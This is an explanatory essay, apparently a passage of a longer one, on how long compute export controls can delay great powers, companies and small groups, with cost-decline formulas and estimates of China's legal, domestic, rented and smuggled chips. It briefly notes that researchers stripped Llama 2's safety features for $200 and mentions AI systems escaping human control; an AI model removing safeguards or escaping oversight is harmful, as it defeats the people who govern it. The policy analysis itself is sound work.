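# Why compute controls stop working at different times against states, companies and small groups

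## What do compute controls hold back, and what does it mean for their window to close?

Compute controls are rules that limit who may obtain or use the specialised chips behind advanced artificial intelligence. "Compute" means processing power, which engineers count in chips or in FLOP, the single arithmetic operations a chip performs. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose training runs pass a set size, and several research groups have drafted treaties that would cap training worldwide.

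Many supporters of compute controls hope to delay the arrival or spread of dangerous AI so that societies have time to build defences. The length of the delay depends on who is trying to get past the controls. A government with its own chip industry, a company with investors and lawyers, and a terrorist cell face quite different obstacles, and there is no obvious reason for those obstacles to stop working at the same time.

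### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers process an enormous amount of data and adjust the weights a little at each step until the model performs well. To run the trained model, a computer loads the finished weights, takes in a question and calculates an answer.

The two jobs differ hugely in size. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use a figure of 2 × 10^25 operations for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They take Nvidia's H100 chip to perform 990 trillion operations a second at its peak, and assume that a training run achieves 30% of that. On those figures a single H100 would need more than 2,000 years for the job, and 10,000 of them would need about eleven weeks. The chips also have to exchange results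 constantly while they work, so developers have packed them into one site with very fast links between them. (This last requirement is loosening. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest runs.)

A frontier model, one at the leading edge of the field, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, come to about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary external drive. A company with millions of customers does need vast amounts of compute to run a model, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a model for all its users generally takes many times the compute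 used to train it. A group that wants one copy for its own purposes doesn't need that much. It also needs little money or compute to alter the copy. Researchers removed the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published, with $200 and one chip.

Compute controls therefore limit the training of models much more effectively than their use. Barnett concludes that a government worried about a catastrophically dangerous model should stop anyone from training it. Once the model exists, the government would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, and could not verify that the developer had deleted all the copies.

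### Where the chips come from, and the kinds of control

Few companies can make an AI chip, and most of them depend on each other. Nvidia designs the chips and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. A handful of firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI processors at over 90%, and TSMC's share of contract manufacturing of advanced chips at about 90% in 2020. Those figures are some years old, but Barnett still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated in 2026. The chain is also hard to copy, because EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

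This is what makes chips attractive to regulators. A published algorithm or a leaked set of weights can spread at almost no cost, while a chip is an object that somebody has to build, ship, house and power. AI chips are also a tiny part of the industry, roughly one in every 400,000 chips made in 2022, so rules about them can leave phones and laptops alone. The controls that governments use or have proposed come in five main kinds:

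- Export bans forbid the sale of advanced chips to particular countries or firms, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces their extension to chipmaking equipment and, more recently, to remote cloud computing.
- Chip tracking follows the hardware after the sale, as under the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would make companies verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations.
- Cloud customer checks oblige firms that rent out chips to find out who the customer is and what the computing is for, much as banks must know their clients.
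- Training thresholds attach duties or prohibitions to any training run above a set number of operations.
- International agreements would commit several states to common limits and let each verify the others' compliance, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example.

Ansari sorted twenty hardware-level mechanisms by readiness and found that export bans, cloud records and physical inspection are usable today. On-chip meters, remote off-switches and cryptographic proof of what a chip has trained still need years of research, and a treaty between rivals would need these tools most. Governments can also choose to apply even the usable controls only partially. The US, for example, decided to sell China the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*,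 think this decision helps Chinese firms make up for their shortage of compute in the short term.

### The bridge strategy

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the podcaster Wiblin that there has been very little clarity or agreement about the goal of the existing export bans. One common answer is that they are meant to help win a race. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as half of a paired strategy, in which Washington restricts China's supply of compute and expands its own in order to reach artificial general intelligence first. On that view, the measure of success is the gap between the two countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that export controls alone will slow China enough to give the United States the time it wants.

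The bridge strategy needs a different measure. Its supporters accept that the control will eventually fail and ask what defences will be in place when it does. Sastry and colleagues conclude that progress in hardware and software will bring risky capabilities within reach of computers that no regulator can monitor, so society should use the large, governable machines while it can to develop defences against the risks that small ones will pose later. The most drastic version comes from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button to cut AI* quotes his proposal for the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. This fits his wider programme in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), which is to speed up technology in general but defensive technology most of all.

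The two readings overlap in practice. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends a longer American lead over China, partly "to buy more time to manage risks", and also recommends technologies that help society withstand disruption by AI. A government could pursue both, but if it gained the lead and never built the defences, the bridge strategy would have failed even though the export ban had worked.

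*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of defence: those that make a harmful use harder to attempt, those that stop the attempt from succeeding, and those that limit the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these might be better detection of intruders, AI-assisted defence of the network, and spare equipment with a plan for rapid repair. None of these defences depends on keeping the attacker away from chips, so once they are in place, compute controls can lapse without disaster.

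A control therefore only has to last until people have built defences. This strategy assumes that somebody will build them, which could be wrong, since Bernardi and colleagues observe that adaptation usually takes deliberate planning. It also assumes that a workable defence is possible. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) warn in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that even a very good model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The strategy also suits some dangers better than others. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner recommends adaptation against people who misuse AI, because societies have long experience with the misuse of new tools, but is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

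### What a window is

A window is the period in which a compute control still keeps a given actor from a given dangerous capability. Nobody can say how long an export ban will keep working without specifying whom it is meant to stop, and from doing what.

A window stays open while the compute an actor can gather despite the control is less than the capability takes to produce, and the actor cannot get hold of a finished model. It closes if the actor gets enough chips through smuggling, domestic production, a loophole or more money. It also closes if the capability becomes cheap enough to train, as tends to happen when methods and hardware improve, or if somebody publishes, leaks or steals the weights, so that the actor no longer has to train a model.

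The same control can therefore have several windows. Toner points out that export bans are useless for preventing anyone from stacking eight AI chips in a basement. They are far more realistic for limiting how many players can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. An official who says the ban has failed and another who says it is working may both be right if they are talking about different actors.

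Controls can also get credit for limits they don't cause. A lone person could not afford a frontier training run even if every chip were on open sale, so the price stops them rather than the export ban. For some capabilities, the window never opens. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. If a specialised model of that size could do serious harm, controls on giant clusters would miss it.

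(The word has other uses in this literature. Barnett means the time in which governments can still set up a system of restraint, and Ansari means the time in which chipmaking remains concentrated enough for controls in hardware. Both are deadlines for building a control. Neither gives the date on which a particular actor gets past it.)

When the window closes depends as much on the capability as on the actor. Toner separates fixed-capability targets from frontier targets. A fixed capability is a known level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The frontier is whatever the best model can do at the time, so it moves. Sastry and colleagues expect the compute needed for any particular level to fall while the compute needed for the frontier rises. A state short of chips could therefore learn to reproduce older models while falling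 further behind the newest. The window for controls on that state would then have closed for the older models' capabilities but not for the frontier.

Which of the two matters depends on the harm. A large lead at the frontier gives little protection against an engineered pandemic once the necessary capability is cheap to obtain. If the concern is a rival gaining a decisive military advantage, the lead matters most. Some people argue that the frontier matters most in both cases, because whoever has the best model can use it to defend against attackers with worse ones. Toner grants that this can work to some extent and treats it as one part of adaptation. This kind of defense seems most plausible in cybersecurity, where a stronger model might find and fix a flaw before a weaker one can exploit it, and least plausible in biology.

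Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest spenders. They call the time before these capabilities reach malicious or irresponsible actors the critical period. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones the adaptation buffer. Good forecasting can lengthen this buffer, because defenders who see a capability coming can start preparing before it arrives. The buffer ends when almost anyone can get the capability. A well-resourced state may get it much sooner, so the window for controls on that state can close long before the buffer ends.

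### Three classes of actor, and the cases in between

Pilz and colleagues rank actors by how much they spend on training, and Ansari ranks them by how well they could tamper with a governed chip. To work out when a control will stop working against each actor, it is more useful to ask what that actor is short of.

A great power has money and engineers but is short of chips. Because it writes its own laws, foreign rules constrain it only by limiting the hardware it can get. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that finished Nvidia modules give Chinese laboratories chips they could never have fabricated themselves. Such a state can try to make or smuggle chips. If it has signed an agreement to limit AI, it can also try to hide the chips it owns.

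Law and capital limit a company that buys or rents chips openly. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, which most firms couldn't afford even without regulation. The few that can have offices, bank accounts and customers within a government's reach, so a government can enforce a training-compute threshold against them. The threshold stops working if the law changes or if training a dangerous model takes less compute than the threshold.

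A small group is a non-state actor without a large lawful business, such as a lone person, a terrorist cell or most criminal gangs. It lacks both money and skill, and training a large model is difficult engineering even for people who have the chips. Legal duties hardly deter someone already planning a crime. But a small group has less need to train a model, because it can download an open-weight one or pay for access to somebody else's. Kyle Chan notes in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* that several hundred dollars buys the use of models that perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Compute controls do nothing about paid access, which is left to the seller's safeguards.

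Many actors don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. Middle powers have the money and legal authority of a state but no advanced chip industry, and many can still import the chips they want. Barnett worries that governments might stockpile chips before a future prohibition, and points out that the absolute number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing fast. An isolated state under sanctions has fewer chips and less money, so its ability to train models may be closer to a poor company's than a great power's. But it may also have an intelligence service capable of stealing model weights, and then it wouldn't need to train the model itself.

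A rich criminal organisation has money but no lawful business to lose. It can hire people with some of the skills it lacks, and it could divide a large job among several cloud providers so that none sees enough to report. Ansari puts well-resourced non-state actors in a separate tier and says they can mount selective physical attacks on chips when they operate from a permissive jurisdiction.

State-backed companies are perhaps the hardest case to classify. They trade like any other firm, but the government whose laws are supposed to restrain them may want them to succeed. If foreign export bans also cut them off from the best hardware, they are held back by the same chip shortage as the great power that backs them, whatever their legal form.

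## How do falling training costs give each budget its own deadline?

The cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so developers with smaller budgets will later be able to afford capabilities that only the richest can afford today. In 2017, training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. These figures, collected by Pilz and colleagues, imply that the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year for the photograph sorter and about 3.2 a year for a model matching GPT-3.

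If the fall is reasonably steady, it is possible to work out roughly when a given budget will be enough.

### Followers arrive while leaders move on

Pilz and colleagues describe two steps in turning money into AI performance. Developers first buy computing operations, and better chips give them more operations per dollar. They then use those operations to train a model, and better training methods (usually called algorithms) give more performance per operation.

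Progress in either step lowers the price of a given level of performance, so more people can afford that level. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same progress also raises the performance that a given budget buys, which they call the performance effect.

A leading AI company, a smaller firm and a hobbyist might each keep their yearly training budget constant. The leading company would be the first to train a model with some dangerous capability X. After some years of progress, the smaller firm could train a model with X on its old budget. By then, the same progress would have given the leading company a model with an even more dangerous capability Y. Later still, the hobbyist could train a model with X too. The access effect therefore limits how long controls can keep X from smaller developers, even if the leader stays as far ahead as ever.

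The model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors have access to the same chips and methods, and that each trains its own models. None of these assumptions is quite true. The largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, and a group that copies the weights of a finished model doesn't pay to train it.

### The waiting-time formula

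Suppose that a capability costs C dollars to train today and that the cost falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it costs C/r^t. An actor with a budget of B dollars can afford it once C/r^t has fallen to B, and solving for t gives the wait:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

A hypothetical capability costs $1 billion to train today. If each year chips give 1.37 times as many operations per dollar and better algorithms cut the operations needed by a factor of 3, the cost falls by a factor r of 1.37 × 3, or about 4.1, a year. A developer with $100 million would have to wait about 1.6 years, one with $1 million about 4.9 years and one with $10,000 about 8.2 years. If algorithms improve by a factor of 6 a year instead, the waits shrink to about 1.1, 3.3 and 5.5 years.

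Because the formula uses a logarithm, every tenfold cut in the budget adds the same delay, 1.6 years at the slower rate. For a capability that initially costs $1 billion, someone with $100 million would wait 1.6 years and someone with $10,000 would wait about 8 years. The second wait is only five times as long, although the budget is ten thousand times smaller.

The formula also implies that a control adds little delay if it only makes chips more expensive. If a smuggler charges double, the buyer's money buys half as many chips, which adds ln(2)/ln(r) to the wait. That is about six months at the slower rate and four at the faster one, whatever the buyer's budget. Even a tenfold mark-up would add only 1.6 years at the slower rate. To cause a longer delay, a control has to stop the buyer from getting enough chips at any price.

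A great power doesn't have to wait. Its budget is already larger than C, so money doesn't limit it and a higher price hardly matters. The same calculation works with chips instead of dollars. A state that had a tenth of the chips it needed, and couldn't get more or better ones, would have to rely on better algorithms. It would wait about 2.1 years if algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year, or 1.3 years if they improved by a factor of 6. The real wait depends on how many chips the state can make or smuggle in the meantime.

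Companies differ from states and small groups because their budgets can grow. If a budget grows by a factor of g each year, the formula's denominator becomes ln(r × g). A firm that starts at $100 million and doubles its spending every year would wait 1.1 years rather than 1.6. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would have the same effect.

These dates are the earliest at which each budget could cover one successful training run. They leave out salaries, data and failed attempts, and a group without skilled engineers would take longer even if it had the money. Costs may also stop falling. If they stopped after another thousandfold drop, the $1 million budget would just cover the billion-dollar capability, but the $10,000 budget would never cover it.

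### How fast are costs really falling?

Estimates of hardware progress roughly agree. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, has computing per dollar growing by a factor of about 1.3 a year, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, report that it doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, which is a factor of about 1.4 a year. If only hardware improved, the $1 million budget in the example would not cover the training run for about 22 years. Most of the fall in costs therefore comes from better algorithms, and estimates of how fast they improve vary widely.

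The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper on language models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6 times a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a more recent set of models. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and models often master a new one within a year or two, so it is hard to track progress on any single one for long. The paper fits 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks to one scale. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, more on an easier benchmark and less on a harder one.

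They then had to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute. For this they used the equation

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

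This result is less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on k. The original Llama family gives a yearly factor of 5 and Llama 2 gives 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, for reasons Ho and colleagues could not explain. With statistical uncertainty included, their range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

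The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a level of capability falls once a developer has reached it. For each level, the analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement of each level falls by a factor of 60. Unlike the 2024 paper, the analysis includes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Overall, MIRI expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

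A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that a few wasteful models drive the result. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 are widely thought to have made up for poor algorithms with huge amounts of compute. If so, any competent follower could match them with far less compute.

This is a good objection to using 60 as the general pace of algorithmic progress. It is a weaker objection to using 60 to estimate when a window will close, because a follower benefits just as much whether the leader was wasteful or the follower's methods are new. But waste can be eliminated only once, so it seems plausible that costs fall very fast in the first year after a capability appears and more slowly after that. If so, it would be a mistake to apply a factor of 60 for several years running.

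*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate at the low end, about 2.1 times a year for 2012 to 2023, based on adding up the gains from individual inventions. The table applies the waiting-time formula to each rate for the billion-dollar capability, with hardware still improving by a factor of 1.37 a year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Wait with $100 million | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $10,000 |
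|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.2 years | 6.5 years | 10.9 years |
| 3 (the 2024 paper) | 1.6 years | 4.9 years | 8.2 years |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 1.1 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 20 (MIRI's expectation) | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 3.5 years |
| 60 (MIRI's highest estimate) | 0.5 years | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |

The assumed rate of cost decline changes the wait for a $10,000 budget by more than eight years, but the wait for a $100 million budget by less than two. Forecasts about companies are therefore uncertain by fewer years than forecasts about individuals. A government that plans on a factor of 3 is relying on data that end in 2023, and both studies with newer models suggest that costs are falling faster.

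### Some improvements only help large training runs

In the formula, a better algorithm reduces training costs by the same proportion for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested this and found that the reduction is greater for larger training runs.

They trained small language models and removed modern improvements one at a time to see how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, a design that was standard before 2017. Even with generous allowances for the inventions they couldn't test, the total factor stayed under 100, whereas the 2024 paper had estimated 22,000 over the same period.

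Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In these experiments its advantage over the LSTM grew as the models got better, from a factor of 7.9 at a modest standard of accuracy to 29 at a stricter one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 and got a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from contributed a further factor of 3.7. In total they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, nearly all of it from changes that help mainly in large training runs.

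*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. It calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally whatever the size of the training run, and compute-dependent if it does little until the run is large. In their experiments, several compute-independent advances together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5, even for small models. The compute-dependent advances made the smallest models worse.

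This could mean a much longer wait for small actors. A gain of less than 100-fold over eleven years is at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the formula gives a wait of about 16 years for the $10,000 budget, roughly twice as long as at 3-fold a year.

Sixteen years is probably too long. Gundlach and colleagues got their low total at the accuracy of a model trained with about 10^15 operations, which a single H100 can perform in a second or two. Even at an older price of about 10^17 operations per dollar, $10,000 buys 10^21 operations, which is a million times more and much closer to the scale at which the big gains appear. Their figures for large runs are also extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million weights, so the effect could be larger or smaller than they estimate. Ho and colleagues accept that progress may be faster for large training runs than for small ones, but didn't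 have enough data to check. MIRI's method avoids part of the problem by directly measuring how little compute a follower needed, but it works only for models that developers actually trained.

### Can compute controls slow the fall, and can AI speed it up?

Researchers need chips for their experiments, so a compute control might slow r itself, which would make the wait longer than the formula gives. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because researchers need scale both to make the most valuable inventions work and to see that they work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute also drives better algorithms.

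Barnett came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments used. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

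His count covers only published experiments and leaves out failed attempts and the later, larger tests that convinced developers to adopt an idea. The compute used to develop innovations is also rising. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation will need hardware equal to around 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might start to matter.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress, had objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though very few training runs happen at full scale. Josephson grants this but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now takes dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher has. On this view, a rival state with a decent stock of chips can keep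 inventing new algorithms, while someone with eight chips will miss most of the important discoveries.

A small group, however, can use methods that others publish, so the number of experiments it can run itself hardly matters. Compute controls on small groups therefore barely change r, which depends on what well-equipped laboratories discover and publish.

AI systems could also raise r. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that AI may automate relatively early the ordinary research and engineering that produces better algorithms. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the work by Ho and colleagues, notes the view that full automation of AI research could make progress much faster than a factor of 6. There are signs that the gains have begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member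 of the evaluation group METR describing efficiency gains as "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research.

How far this can go depends on which side is right in the earlier disagreement about experiments. If discovering new algorithms takes ever more compute, automated researchers will run short of chips just as human ones do. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out a runaway in which software improves itself without more hardware. If Barnett's view is closer to the truth, many AI researchers could make a lot of progress on a modest number of chips.

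Faster progress inside a laboratory shortens everyone else's wait only once its methods spread. If a company's AI systems find a way to train a model for a tenth of the cost, the company can keep the method secret, and a small group's costs stay the same. The group's wait shortens if the company publishes the method, an employee takes it to a competitor, or others discover it independently. So a government that wants to delay small groups for longer may gain more from secrecy about training methods than from slightly tighter chip controls.

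### Do the leaders keep their edge?

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the lead will fade. They call a model "meek" if its developer has a small, fixed budget, and they expect meek models to end up almost as good as the best ones.

Their argument rests on diminishing returns. Loss measures a language model's errors in predicting text, so lower is better. Part of the loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. In their formula, the avoidable part is proportional to C^(−0.155), where C now stands for training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Each tenfold increase in C therefore removes about 30% of the avoidable loss that remains. The leader keeps spending more for smaller and smaller improvements, while better chips and algorithms lower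 the meek model's loss along the same curve.

They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies the budget by about 3.6 every year. For both, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8. Under these assumptions, the gap in loss between their models is widest after a little over three years. After ten years, the gap is less than half its peak, even though the second developer then spends over 300,000 times as much as the first.

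The evidence from real models is mixed. Among commercial models, the gap in test scores between the best and those that are cheap to run has narrowed quickly. But when Gundlach and colleagues used model size as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or even seemed to grow. Small developers who want to train their own models, rather than run someone else's, therefore have little reason for optimism.

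Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with nearly the same loss could therefore differ widely in capability. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning, since it can teach skills that go beyond imitating human text.

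A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether the gap between the leader and the meek model closes depends on what one measures. It proves that if the measure has a ceiling, as a test score does at 100%, the gap always shrinks to nothing in the long run. If the measure has no ceiling, the gap lasts unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

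Two models can be converging on one measure and still be far apart on another. Suppose an AI agent has to complete a long chain of steps and fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing about 690. An improvement of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step lets it do a job ten times as long. A leader that keeps reducing its error rate may therefore seem stuck on a benchmark while it takes on much bigger tasks.

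For dangers with a threshold, Fogelson and colleagues' result supports the waiting-time formula. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, a better model may add little to the harm. If the chips and methods available to other actors keep improving, compute controls can then only delay those actors. Other dangers have no obvious ceiling, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit at once, or depend on who is ahead, such as the ability to outmanoeuvre an active defender. For these, compute controls could preserve a lead for as long as they keep the rival's computing power growing more slowly than the leader's. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the meek models paper, concludes that governments may need to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well as restrict compute.

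Even where the gap eventually closes, it widens first, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that convergence may take a long time. This matters for defenders who plan to rely on having better models than attackers. A company that uses its best model to find flaws in a hospital's software may have several years in which weaker models would miss many of them. But a program has a limited number of flaws, and attackers' models will eventually be able to find nearly all of them too, so the hospital has to install the repairs before then.

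## How long can export controls keep a great power short of chips?

A great power isn't limited by money, so an export ban delays it only while it is short of chips. China is the best-measured case because several research groups have tried to count the chips it obtained despite the American controls.

### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese companies import some chips legally, buy others from Chinese designers such as Huawei, buy smuggled ones, and rent time on chips in foreign data centres. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up all four sources and estimated that their combined computing capacity equalled that of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article estimated the total from what China's AI models need for training and daily use, and reached nearly the same number. The two analysts worked independently,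 but they trust the figure only to within a factor of ten.

The table gives an estimate for each source as of roughly the end of 2025. Its figure for smuggled chips is the newer, higher one from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which would raise the total to about 3 million.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
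| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |

China could keep importing chips legally largely because Nvidia redesigned its products to fit each new rule. When the US banned the A100 in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had slower links to other chips but about the same arithmetic power as the originals. The US banned those a year later, so Nvidia made the much weaker H20. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US restricted them too, in April 2025.

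The figure of 904,000 for Chinese designers overstates what China can make alone. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of that, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled many of these parts before US rules cut off the supply.

Rented capacity is the largest item and the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) estimates it at about 670,000 H100-equivalents, though the true figure could be much higher. Companies seem able to use distant chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data back and forth, but a whole run can take place inside one foreign data centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia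 chips in Southeast Asia.

China's share of the world's compute depends on which chips one counts. ChinaTalk's figure for China, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is about a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out rented and smuggled chips, finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time.

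### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI estimated the quantity of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains and the other on chips for sale inside China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because nearly every smuggled chip goes missing from a supply chain and is later offered for sale in China.

Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total, and courts have yet to test most of the allegations. Epoch AI lowered the figure to allow for false reports and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is that about 530,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

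The estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling assumed to have been detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 80%, with a central value of 25% (a footnote gives the range as 10% to 60%). It had little direct evidence, so it drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate implies that the known cases account for roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents that arrived. Those cases would imply a total of 1.3 million if investigators had found 10% of the smuggling, and about 165,000 if they had found 80%.

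The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, and that most sold between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added about a fifth for chips that buyers obtain in other ways. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

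Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first, and arrived at 660,000 through the end of 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than that of either estimate. That would be reasonable if their errors were independent, but both rely on some of the same press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

At the median, smuggled chips would be about a third of the compute inside China. If rented capacity is included, as in the table, the share falls to about a fifth. At the top of the interval, most of the compute inside China would be smuggled.

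Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. ChinaTalk's median was 452,000, partly because it assumed that fewer of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell models. Epoch AI's median for 2025 alone is 480,000, three times its figure for 2024. Epoch AI doesn't predict whether the growth will continue, because investigators have disrupted several large operations and the US has loosened its rules on legal sales.

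The uncertainty hardly matters for judging whether China has enough chips to train a model like GPT-4. Even 290,000 H100s could have trained GPT-4 in under three days, at the efficiency assumed earlier, if they had all been in one place. It matters much more for estimating how many people China's AI systems could serve, or how many chips a treaty inspector would have to look for.

### What China can make for itself

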